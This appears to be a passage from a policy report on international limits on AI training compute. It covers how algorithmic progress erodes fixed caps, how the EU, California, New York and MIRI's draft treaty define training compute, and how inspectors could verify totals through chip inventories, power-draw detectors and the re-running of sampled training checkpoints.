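Suppose a developer's largest run is 1e26 FLOP, and better software cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. If the government forbids all new runs for two years and then allows 1e27 FLOP, the next model uses ten times the compute and software that is nine times as efficient, a 90-fold jump in effective compute in one step. If the government instead allows runs of up to 1e26 FLOP during those two years, the developer releases better models along the way, and the jump at the end is only tenfold. The build-up argument is therefore much stronger against a moratorium than against a per-run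 cap, except for improvements that pay off only in very large runs.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets out two conditions for a limit on training compute to cause rapid progress later. Somebody must suddenly lift or evade the limit, and progress must be able to catch up to roughly where it would have been without the limit. A government could avoid lifting the limit suddenly by raising it in small steps, but it couldn't do much about evasion or theft of the unused improvements.

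There is also some doubt about how fast software would improve in the meantime. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In the model, spending on compute also produces better algorithms, so slower growth in compute slows progress through both smaller runs and worse software. The model assumes that AI will not improve its own software faster and faster without more chips. Lifland is worried about the period when AI is speeding up its own development, so the two arguments partly concern different situations.

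If Whitfill and colleagues are right, a total has an advantage over a plain per-run cap, because experiments count towards it and a tight total would therefore constrain software research too. But a developer could free up compute for research by dropping customers, and Anthropic's recent figures suggest that some would at least consider it. Only a sublimit on research compute, such as the share cap that Lifland proposes, would prevent this.

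Such a sublimit needs a boundary between research and everything else, and Lifland himself describes how a company could get around one. Models that supposedly serve outside customers could do AI research and pass the results back to the company. The company could also use a competitor's publicly available model to do the research. Auditors would have to look for both, as well as for undeclared chips. Under a plain total, they would only have to look for undeclared chips, because the other two methods just move compute between categories.

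### How quickly a fixed number weakens

Better software also weakens a limit even when everyone obeys it. The table shows how much compute developers would have needed at the start to match what a run of 1e24 FLOP could do three years later.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Gain after three years | Work done by 1e24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 8 | 8e24 |
| 3x | 27 | 2.7e25 |
| 6x | 216 | 2.2e26 |
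| 9x | 729 | 7.3e26 |
| 16x | 4,096 | 4.1e27 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 500, and researchers haven't ruled out either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put the rate at roughly 2x to 6x a year. MIRI's draft agreement uses 3x, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6x.

That paper places models on a common scale of ability and estimates how much of their improvement comes from compute. Among models that share a training recipe, multiplying compute by 2.72 (the mathematical constant e) raises the score by 0.168. Algorithmic progress raises the score by 0.297 a year with compute held constant. A year of better algorithms therefore raises the score as much as 0.297 / 0.168 ≈ 1.77 such multiplications, which is equivalent to increasing compute about 6x (2.72 to the power of 1.77). The 0.168 is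 the weak point, because few developers train several models of different sizes with the same recipe. Across the three families of models in the paper, the estimate ranges from 1x (no progress) to 50x. Using only models with the best algorithms of their time gives 9x, with a range from 3x to 40x. A rate of 16x is high but well within both ranges.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on a single rate of algorithmic progress. An earlier estimate had put the gains at 22,000x over ten years, or about 2.7x a year, but the paper's experiments suggest that they depend on scale. For models trained with about 1e16 FLOP, the ten-year gain could be as low as 20x, or 1.35x a year, which is less than chips improved over the same period. At the scale of 2023's models, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with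 the transformer, which today's language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

A treaty's low limit could weaken more slowly than the headline rates suggest, because small permitted runs may benefit less from new ideas than frontier runs do. However, 1e24 FLOP is a hundred million times larger than the small runs in that comparison. A limit might also work well for years and then lose most of its effect because of one invention. Epoch AI adds that most software progress may come from better training data, and that changing some of the assumptions could move some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

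A fixed limit would still slow progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year. If software improves 3x a year, the combined growth is 15x a year. A freeze on compute would leave only the 3x from software, or about 40% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If software improves 6x a year, slightly more than half of the growth would remain. These shares assume that software would keep improving at the same rate under a freeze.

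The drafters could write a limit that falls each year, for instance to a third of the previous year's level. If the true rate were 6x, that limit would be eight times too loose after three years, and if it were 2x, more than three times too strict. The estimates are so far apart that any schedule fixed in advance is unlikely to be right for long.

### Transfers, weights and a cap inside the total

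Drafters could compromise between one free total and rigid categories in several ways. They could copy the naval rule of 1930 and let developers move a limited amount between categories. Suppose the developer in the example has allowances of 7 for final runs, 16 for experiments and 27 for customers, in units of 1e25 FLOP. It could move as much as it liked out of final runs but could add no more than 10%, or 0.7, to them. This would let a company respond to a sudden rush of customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, without breaking the treaty. But somebody would still have to sort every job into one of the three categories.

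Weights are more flexible. Suppose each FLOP counts five times in a final run, twice in an experiment and once in serving customers. The developer's original plan comes to 7 × 5 + 66 × 2 + 27 = 194, and the treaty sets a ceiling of 100. If the developer keeps its run and its customers, it has 38 left, enough for 19 units of experiments, slightly more than the 16 it had under the plain ceiling. But it can no longer triple its final run, because the run alone would come to 21 × 5 = 105, which is over the ceiling.

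But weights reward false labels. A developer that labeled final training as customer service would cut its count by four-fifths. Under a plain total, labels don't affect the count, so developers have no reason to lie about them. People would also disagree about which weights to use, and science couldn't settle the matter, much as it can't settle whether to compare the warming effects of greenhouse gases over 20 years or 100.

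A per-run cap within the total looks like the best compromise. With a cap of 7e25 FLOP, the developer couldn't triple its run but could otherwise divide its 5e26 FLOP freely. Inspectors would need to recognise large runs rather than classify every experiment and customer answer.

The total also makes it harder to get around the per-run cap by generating training data with several models of the maximum size. Here, training seven such models would take 4.9e26 FLOP, nearly the whole year's allowance. The total has this effect only if it is a small multiple of the cap. If a country has 1e28 FLOP a year and a cap of 1e26, training ten models at the cap uses only a tenth of its total.

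Neither limit stops a developer from putting most of its allowance into experiments, though. If its researchers make software three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run at the cap of 7e25 FLOP will achieve what would have taken 1.9e27 FLOP at the start, which is more than the company had planned to use in total in the first year. The drafters would have to keep lowering both limits, and the companies that did the most research would force them to do so fastest.

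## What counts as training compute, and how far does the total depend on it?

A developer's training compute for one year can be several times higher under one sensible counting rule than under another. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have defined training compute, and they agree that pre-training and post-training count. They differ on whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Their definitions cover single models, so a yearly total would need further rules.

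### One developer's year

Suppose a treaty caps each developer's training compute at 1e27 FLOP a year. One developer uses its chips like this:

| Use | FLOP in the year | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4e26 | 4e26 |
| Post-training | 2e26 | 6e26 |
| Generating synthetic data | 1e26 | 7e26 |
| Experiments | 8e26 | 1.5e27 |
| Answering customers | 1e27 | 2.5e27 |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. Experiments here include trial runs, abandoned runs and the training of models that the company never releases.

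If the counting rule stops after synthetic data, the developer has used 7e26 FLOP and has 3e26 to spare. If experiments count as well, the total is 1.5e27 and the developer must cut a third of it. If everything counts, the total is 2.5e27, more than six times the figure for pre-training alone, and the developer must cut 60%.

Few people would call it training when a model answers customers' questions, but future models may keep learning while they do this. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether all the compute used to run such a model should count as training compute.

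Raising the cap to match a wider rule would affect companies differently. Suppose a second company has the same figures in the first three rows but uses only 2e26 FLOP on experiments because it learns from its rivals' results. Its total including experiments is 9e26 FLOP, which complies with the original cap. A cap of 1.5e27 FLOP would just fit the first company's total but let the second increase its compute by two-thirds.

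### Four definitions

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties for its developer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute. They aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

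California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 1e26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. New York's governor signed an amendment to the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's compute definition almost word for word.

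These three laws use compute to decide which developers must follow safety rules, whereas MIRI's annotated draft treaty limits how much compute may be used. The treaty defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, explicitly including reinforcement learning and large searches for the best training settings.

| | European Commission | California and New York | MIRI's annotated draft |
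|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count |
| Unpublished synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned | Not in the definitions |
| Exploratory experiments | Don't count | Not mentioned | Count as separate runs if they train a model |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | Doesn't count | Not mentioned | Not in the definitions |
| One 8-bit operation | Counts as one | Counts as one | Counts as one |
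| One 32-bit operation | Counts as one | Counts as one | Probably counts as two |

The Commission's definition gives a total of 7e26 FLOP for the developer above. California's gives 6e26 if synthetic data doesn't count as part of the training run. MIRI's gives as much as 1.4e27, because it includes the experiments but apparently not the synthetic data. The developer would be below the cap by the first two definitions and as much as 40% above it by MIRI's.

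### Data that a model generates

Generating synthetic data can take far more compute than training on it. A model does about two operations per parameter to generate a token (a word or piece of a word). It does about six to learn from one, two to predict the token and four to work out how to correct the parameters.

The European Commission gives the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten for training. If the samples are equally long and the same model generates and learns from them, the work per parameter, for each token in a sample, is:

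- 100 × 2 = 200 operations to generate all the samples;
- 10 × 6 = 60 operations to train on the ten good ones.

The Commission's rule for systemic risk counts all 260, because the developer needed all 100 samples to find the best ten. A rule that excluded the rejected samples would count 80, and one that included only the compute used to change the parameters would count 60. The Commission uses a rule close to the last one for less powerful models, counting only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates".

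The narrow rule could also exclude the compute that reinforcement learning uses to generate attempts. If this is three-quarters of the developer's 2e26 FLOP of post-training, the post-training row could fall to 5e25 FLOP.

The guidelines exempt synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since developers may not be able to tell it from other text on the internet. Our developer could therefore publish its synthetic data and take 1e26 FLOP off its total. Its rivals could then use the data too, so most companies would probably publish theirs only if they were close to the limit.

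### Experiments and failed runs

Experiments change the total most in the example, and the Commission excludes most of them. Its guidelines leave out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training method. They also exclude tests of a finished model and failed attempts to generate useful data.

Leaving research compute out of the count makes sense for a rule about one model, because nobody can sensibly divide a year of research among the models that benefited from it. It makes less sense for a yearly cap meant to slow a whole company, since most of the company's training compute may go into research.

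The exemption may also shrink as AI systems take over more of the research. If an AI agent reads the results of an experiment and rewrites the training code, the lessons aren't learnt only by humans. Read literally, the exemption would cover an experiment run by a person but not the same experiment run by an agent.

Failed runs are harder to classify. Large runs often crash, and engineers restart them from the last saved copy of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the repeated work should count twice, and whether a new training technique should count if it made the model no better. The Commission's general rule covers compute that contributed to the model's abilities, which suggests that work lost in a crash doesn't count. For a yearly total, counting everything the chips did, including work lost in crashes, would be simpler. This would disadvantage developers with unreliable machines,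 but they wouldn't have to prove which hours were useful.

### Models built from other models

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose training the teacher took 4e26 FLOP, generating its answers took 2e25 and training the student on them took 1e25. Under the European Commission's rule, the student's training compute is 3e25 FLOP if the answers are unpublished, because the rule excludes the teacher's training. Aguirre's proposal would include it, for a total of 4.3e26.

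New York's original RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The definition in the amending bill doesn't mention distillation.

A yearly total counts the teacher and the student once each if one company trains both in the same year. But if the teacher belongs to a company in another country, the student's developer benefits from 4e26 FLOP that doesn't appear in its own total. Downloading a free model has the same effect.

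A company that further trains someone else's model can become responsible for it if it adds enough compute. The Commission sets the threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed threshold of 3e25 FLOP, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A company that added 5e25 FLOP to another developer's 3e26 FLOP model would pass the Californian threshold but not the European one, which would be 1e26 FLOP.

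Adding up per-model figures can also count the same work twice. Suppose a developer pre-trains one model with 4e26 FLOP and makes two products from it, each with another 1e26 of post-training. Each product's cumulative total is 5e26, so the two add up to 1e27, although the chips performed only 6e26. A yearly ceiling should therefore count each operation once, in the year when the chip performs it, regardless of which model it belongs to.

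### Number formats

An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that moves its pre-training from 16 to 8 bits can do 8e26 operations on the same chips in the time 4e26 used to take.

The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Under its definition, the switch would raise the developer's yearly total from 7e26 to 1.1e27, which exceeds the cap. A rule that weighted operations by their number of bits would leave the total at 7e26.

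Equal counting is probably better for a limit on what models can do, because if training in 8 bits works nearly as well as in 16, the developer gets almost twice as much training. Weighting is better for comparing a report with a list of chips, because the same chips then give the same total in either format.

The annotated draft on the If Anyone Builds It website uses both methods. For training, it takes either the number of operations or their FP16 equivalent, "whichever is higher", so a developer can't lower its count by changing format. For chips, it multiplies speed by the number of bits. An H100 scores 15,840 with either 16-bit numbers (990 × 16) or 8-bit numbers (1,980 × 8).

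Some developers run models in integer formats to save memory, and a count of only floating-point operations would exclude that work. California's lawmakers avoided this gap by explicitly including integer operations.

### Whose compute is it?

If a developer rents chips from a cloud company and both report the same 4e26 FLOP, the total counts it twice and comes to 8e26. The AI Act counts compute by model and holds the company that puts the model on the market under its own name responsible for it, even if another firm trained it on that company's behalf or owns the chips. That works for a cap on companies, but a cap on countries also needs a rule for chips that a company rents abroad.

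A corporate group could try to stay under a compute threshold by splitting a model's training among its companies. California includes the revenue of affiliates (firms under common control) when deciding whether a developer exceeds $500 million a year and so counts as "large", but its compute test has no such clause. Suppose one company trains a model with 9e25 FLOP and a sister company continues with another 3e25. The total exceeds the 1e26 threshold, but neither company used that much, so on a literal reading the model might have no "frontier developer". A court might well reject that reading. A treaty could avoid the problem by adding up the compute of all affiliates.

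### Estimating FLOP from the model or from the chips

Nobody counts operations one by one. For a standard language model that uses all its parameters for every token, developers can estimate training compute from the size of the model and its data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, and the 6 is the six operations mentioned earlier. If the developer pre-trained a model with 2 trillion parameters on 33 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 2e12 × 3.3e13 ≈ 4e26 FLOP.

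The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's top speed and U the utilisation. With 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 117 days (about 1.01e7 seconds), the result is 100,000 × 1.01e7 × 9.9e14 × 0.40 ≈ 4e26 FLOP, the same as before.

Both formulas are in the guidelines, and both can give badly wrong estimates if the inputs are wrong. Many recent models use only some of their parameters to process each token. For a model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens, the correct estimate is 4.8e24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give 4.8e25, well over the EU's threshold of 1e25.

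D must also include repetitions. One of the Commission's examples is a model that was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in all. An estimate based only on the size of the data set would be too low by a factor of 164.

The hardware formula depends on utilisation, which outsiders usually have to guess. If utilisation is 30% instead of 40%, the developer's pre-training total falls to 3e26 FLOP, and at 50% it rises to 5e26. The European Commission assumes 50% utilisation for an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, which gives about 1e23 FLOP. That is also its rough threshold for calling a model general-purpose. At 40%, the estimate would be 8.6e22 FLOP, below the threshold.

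The two methods can also give different totals because they count different work. To save memory, some developers discard intermediate results and calculate them again when they need them. Repeating all of the prediction step raises the total to eight operations per parameter and token, where the first formula assumes six. The chips perform a third more operations, but the Commission doesn't require developers to include the extra work.

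Developers may use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30%, as long as they document their assumptions. They have to make an estimate before a large pre-training run starts and keep monitoring the total afterwards. For the invented developer, the definition of training compute matters much more than measurement error, because a 30% margin wouldn't change whether it is over the cap. If it reported 7e26 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 4.9e26 to 9.1e26, which is under the cap. If it reported 1.5e27, the true total would be at least 1.05e27, which is over it.

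The margin does matter closer to the cap, where a developer that reported 8e26 FLOP could have used up to 1.04e27. Adding up many runs would reduce the error if some estimates were too high and others too low, but not if the developer assumed the same low utilisation for every run.

### Is compute a poor proxy?

Even a perfect count of FLOP wouldn't measure how capable or dangerous a model is. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this makes training compute a bad way to choose which models to regulate. They know of no research showing that models above 1e26 FLOP are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended that threshold as a rough way to cover the next generation of models.

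In September 2024, shortly before the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It was much better than its rivals at mathematics and coding, but its advantage did not come from vastly more training compute, as many people had expected of the next big model. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many leading models at coding and almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Such models do better when they use more compute to reason before answering. That compute is inference, so a limit on training compute does not cover it.

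A fixed threshold can also catch too many models, because as compute gets cheaper, ordinary companies cross a threshold that lawmakers meant for the leading developers. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the EU's 1e25 threshold within months. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who favoured revising it. By April 2026 the Commission hadn't committed to a change.

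Defenders of compute thresholds don't claim that they are precise. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable measure for now, partly because it combines the sizes of a model and its training data in one number. Developers can also work it out before training starts, when they can't yet test what the model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the law uses proxies all the time and that nobody has found a better one among a model's properties.

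Lawmakers have corrected for some of the errors. In Europe, a developer above 1e25 FLOP can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below that threshold. In California, most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies that pass both the compute and the revenue thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York's amendment replaced a compute-based test for large developers with the same revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The revenue test spares small companies but doesn't address dangerous models that took little compute to train.

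A cap needs such corrections even more than a reporting rule does, because it may force a developer to give up a harmless model rather than just fill in some forms. The Commission doesn't treat a weather model trained with 1e24 FLOP as general-purpose AI, but under a plain compute total, training it would use as much of the allowance as training a chatbot with the same compute. Exempting weather models would help, but inspectors would then have to check that the exempt chips were used for that purpose.

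The criticism is weaker against a yearly ceiling meant to slow a company or keep two countries roughly equal. Such a ceiling applies to the whole effort, so no one has to identify the dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves would regulate companies rather than models, and one test they suggest is a company's total yearly spending on AI research or on compute. That total would have included the work on o1 whether OpenAI did it in pre-training or in reinforcement learning.

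### Could each party use its own method?

If the parties can't agree on a counting rule, each could publish its own and stick to it. The Commission already lets developers choose how to estimate their compute, but it specifies what they must include. Under the Moscow Treaty, each side could also decide what to count, because the treaty didn't define a warhead.

Publishing the counting method would help somewhat. If a government announces that experiments count and then leaves them out of its report, others can call the report false by the government's own standard. They could also compare one party's totals from year to year, as long as its method stayed the same. A developer that counted experiments one year and left them out the next would report a 53% drop, from 1.5e27 to 7e26 FLOP, even if its work had not changed.

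But a published method wouldn't make two developers' totals comparable. Two developers that ran identical workloads over a year could honestly report 6e26 and 1.5e27 FLOP under different methods, and a cap of 1e27 would require only the second to cut. Each would have a strong reason to choose the narrowest counting rule it could defend. A published method can therefore support a developer's promise to reduce its own compute by some percentage, but an equal ceiling needs an agreed rule.

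The parties could get closer to an agreed rule if each published separate figures for pre-training, post-training, synthetic data, experiments and inference, as well as the total. Anyone could then add up the categories they think should count. The parties would still have to agree on where one category ends and the next begins, and companies would object to revealing how they divide their chips.

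The parties could also agree to count all compute, including what is used to serve customers, and set a correspondingly higher cap. Companies would dislike this, but it would end arguments about whether experiments, synthetic data and failed runs count, and outsiders could estimate the total without knowing what each chip was doing. California's SB 53 already points in this direction. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and it must aim for ones that people outside the company can verify.

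## How closely could outsiders verify a compute total?

To check a reported compute total, outsiders have to find all of a party's chips and learn what those chips did. They can count chips with existing methods, although they will miss some. Measuring what the chips calculated is much harder, and researchers have so far tested only parts of this measurement, mostly in laboratories. Lifland thinks nearly every proposal for slowing AI needs both checks, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on chips that no auditor sees.

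### Finding the chips

Nvidia sells some AI chips directly to the companies that use them. Others pass through server builders such as Dell, or through a few large distributors and then many small resellers. American officials already try to follow chips along these routes to enforce export controls. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rated ten ways to do this that could be running within about a year, and they think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. Six of the ten concern where the chips are:

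| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Low |
| On-site inspections | High | High |
| Remote video inspections | Medium | Moderate, during setup |
| Video walkthroughs that an auditor directs | Medium | Moderate |
| Random requests to send a chip back | High | Moderate |
| Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server | High | Low |

Auditors can take a random sample of chips and compare their licences, invoices, shipping records and warehouse receipts. This is cheap, but people can forge documents. On-site inspectors compare serial numbers with a list of the chips that should be there, so somebody has to keep that list. The US government knows how many chips it has licensed for export to a buyer over the years, but usually not how many are on site today. Only some foreign data centres have to keep inventory logs and report on them twice a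 year.

Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors indicted three men connected with the server maker Super Micro on charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme included deceiving inspectors about which equipment was still on site. They recommend that inspectors check the identity of the people who show them around and make sure the machines work.

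In the timing method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. This works only for chips that are installed and connected, so it can't locate one stored in a warehouse.

A treaty would also have to cover unregistered chips. New chips are easier to cover because very few factories make them. For existing chips, Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies combine sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data and tips from whistleblowers. They also propose challenge inspections, in which one party demands to see a site it suspects.

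Electricity use helps outsiders estimate compute because large data centres need so much of it. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so a site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, as much as roughly 100,000 American homes. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that the buildings and their power sources are also visible from above. An analyst can use satellite images of a new substation and rows of cooling equipment to estimate how many chips would fit, but not to tell whether the chips have arrived. Small clusters don't stand out at all.

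Estimates of China's compute give some idea of how far off outsiders can be. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, Chinese companies got about a fifth of their compute from rented chips abroad in November 2026. ChinaTalk had put the share at more than a third in April, but lowered it after building a new model of China's supply. The article also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Those companies could only have rented or smuggled such chips. Signs like these suggest that somebody used the chips, but outsiders can't tell from them how many there were.

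Hidden chips are harder to find under export controls than under a treaty in one way, because American officials have to look for them in countries where they have no police. Under a treaty, each government would search its own territory. That would help a lot in catching a company that hides chips from its government, but it wouldn't help if the government itself were hiding them.

### From a chip count to a maximum

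Once inspectors have counted the chips, they can work out the most FLOP that those chips could have performed, without knowing anything about the work. They take the hardware formula for training compute and set utilisation to 100%:

maximum FLOP = number of chips × top speed × time

MIRI's drafts would let anyone keep sixteen H100s outside declared facilities. At their top FP16 speed, these chips would take about a week to perform 1e22 FLOP and two years to perform 1e24. An 8-bit format would halve these times, so a careful inspector would base calculations on the fastest format in which developers can train.

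Inspectors can use the same arithmetic to confirm that a small party is complying, without seeing any of its code or logs. One H100 at full speed performs about 3.1e22 FLOP in a year. An owner of fewer than 3,200 H100s therefore can't finish a run of 1e26 FLOP within a year, and a country with fewer than 320,000 can't exceed a yearly ceiling of 1e28 FLOP.

For a large developer, the maximum is too loose to be very useful. The table shows the earlier example of a developer with 100,000 H100s, using two shares also given earlier: Anthropic's 66% for training, research and internal use, and OpenAI's 7% for final runs.

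| One year on 100,000 H100s | FLOP | Maximum is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum from the chip count | 3.1e27 | – |
| All compute at 40% utilisation | 1.25e27 | 2.5 times |
| Training, research and internal use (66%) | 8.2e26 | 3.8 times |
| Final training runs (7%) | 8.7e25 | 36 times |

If a treaty limited training compute to 1e27 FLOP, the developer would be well below the limit even if all of the 66% counted as training. From the chip count alone, inspectors could only conclude that the developer had used between zero and three times the limit.

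Electricity meters could narrow the range. An H100 at full power performs about 1.4e12 operations per joule. If the developer's chips used half as much energy in a year as they would have at full power, the maximum would drop to around 1.6e27 FLOP. This figure is approximate because chips can perform more operations per joule below full power, and inspectors would have to allow for that.

A mix of chips makes the calculation harder. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't give the proportions. An outsider with only the prospectus couldn't calculate a maximum for Anthropic's compute total.

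A chip inventory that is good enough for an aggregate ceiling may be useless for a per-run cap. Suppose inspectors find 95% of a country's 400,000 H100-equivalents. The 20,000 they miss raise the country's maximum yearly compute by about 5%, which hardly matters for an aggregate ceiling. But at 40% utilisation, those 20,000 chips could perform 2.5e26 FLOP in a year, enough for two training runs that each exceed a cap of 1e26 FLOP.

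### Telling training from inference

Chips draw electricity in different patterns when they do different work. In training, the pattern repeats with every update of the parameters.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used this difference to look for hidden training. He clamped a current sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of training, inference and idling. The permitted work was idling, reading prompts and generating text. A program learned what this work looked like from the recordings, without needing examples of training, and flagged whatever looked different.

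The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. In another test, he hid short episodes of training within ordinary inference. The program caught all 188 that he scored, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Other researchers have used labelled examples to teach programs to recognise training. Kimpson describes two such studies from 2026, one by Gargiulo and Kulp and one by Rahman and Tajdari, which reached 97% and 98% accuracy. Both programs did worse on some disguises that weren't in their examples. Detection fell to 43% in one case in Rahman and Tajdari's study. It fell to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's, but a second test raised it to at least 98%. Kimpson's method partly avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on knowing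 the disguise in advance.

His method depends instead on good recordings of permitted work. If the inspectors forget to record one kind of work, the alarm goes off whenever the chip does that work. When he left idling out of the recordings in his test, the alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time, so inspectors would soon notice the mistake. But if the recordings are corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training with no sign that it is broken.

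Kimpson also tested only one chip, so the result may not carry over to a data centre. His model had 168 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest models have, and he didn't test an operator who studies the detector and adapts to it. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is too little data to estimate a rate, but if every chip raised alarms that often, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising them together, as chips in a large training run would.

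A detector of this kind measures how long chips spend on training, so inspectors can calculate a maximum for training alone. If 100,000 H100s trained for 117 days, they performed at most 1e27 FLOP. This maximum is still loose, since the true figure at 40% utilisation would be 4e26, but it is about a third of the maximum for the whole year.

The detector's definition of training may not match the counting rule. Kimpson counts a window as training if it includes a complete update of the parameters. Generating synthetic data or attempts for reinforcement learning involves no updates, so it would probably look like inference. For the developer in the last section, that work could come to 2.5e26 of its 7e26 FLOP of training compute, so the detector would wrongly count more than a third of the total as inference.

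Even ordinary inference may need closer inspection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that if chips run a model capable of AI research, inspectors have to make sure that nobody uses it for that. A current sensor can't distinguish a model helping a customer from one doing AI research.

Inspectors could also watch the network cables. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that only run a model for customers. In an earlier report for MIRI, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart considered limiting the traffic between groups of chips, so that the chips could serve a model but not easily train one together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that goes into and out of a cluster as evidence for later checks, with a method that is meant to work without any processor that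 both sides have to trust. MIRI warns that indirect methods are hard to make reliable against a party that wants to cheat, especially as algorithms become more efficient and developers get better at training across distant sites.

### Re-running a sample of declared work

A developer can save copies of a model's parameters at intervals during training. If it gives an inspector these copies, the code and the data, the inspector can load one copy, repeat the training up to the point where the next was saved, and check whether the results match. If they do, that stretch of training probably happened as the developer described, and the inspector also knows how many FLOP it took.

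An inspector would repeat only a sample of a frontier run, not the whole run. Suppose the developer declares a run of 4e26 FLOP in 1,000 equal stretches and the inspector picks ten at random to repeat. The chance of picking at least one false stretch is 89% (1 − 0.8^10) if 200 are false, but just under 10% if only ten are. Repeating ten stretches takes 4e24 FLOP, four times the compute of the largest training run that MIRI's agreement would allow anyone, and would occupy 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 117 days.

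The results also don't match exactly when the inspector uses a different type of chip, because chips round their results and may add numbers in a different order. For example, if a chip that keeps three digits adds 0.004 to 1.00 twice, it rounds back to 1.00 each time. If it first adds the two small numbers, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Over billions of steps, such differences can grow until an honest developer appears to have cheated. The 2024 paper *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* proposes that both sides calculate in higher precision than they need and then round in an agreed way.

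The equivalent checks for inference are further along. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a system that audits a small fraction of the replies a company sells, to catch the company using a cheaper model than it advertises or charging for too much text. The system slowed the service by less than 1%. Anthropic and several partners have released a prototype called FlashProve, which produces a mathematical proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Producing the proof takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as writing the reply normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A company that proved one reply in a thousand would use about 7% more computing.

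*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design on MIRI's website, combines several of these ideas. Devices on the network cables would record traffic, inspectors would recompute samples of it, and physical monitoring would protect the equipment. One commenter on the design suggests verifying inference first and relying on audits of finished models until there is a good way to verify training.

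Re-running the declared jobs shows that they are genuine, but not that the list is complete. To check for missing jobs, inspectors need the chip count again. If the declared jobs account for 93% of the hours the chips could have run, the developer has to explain the other 7%, for instance with repairs and idle time.

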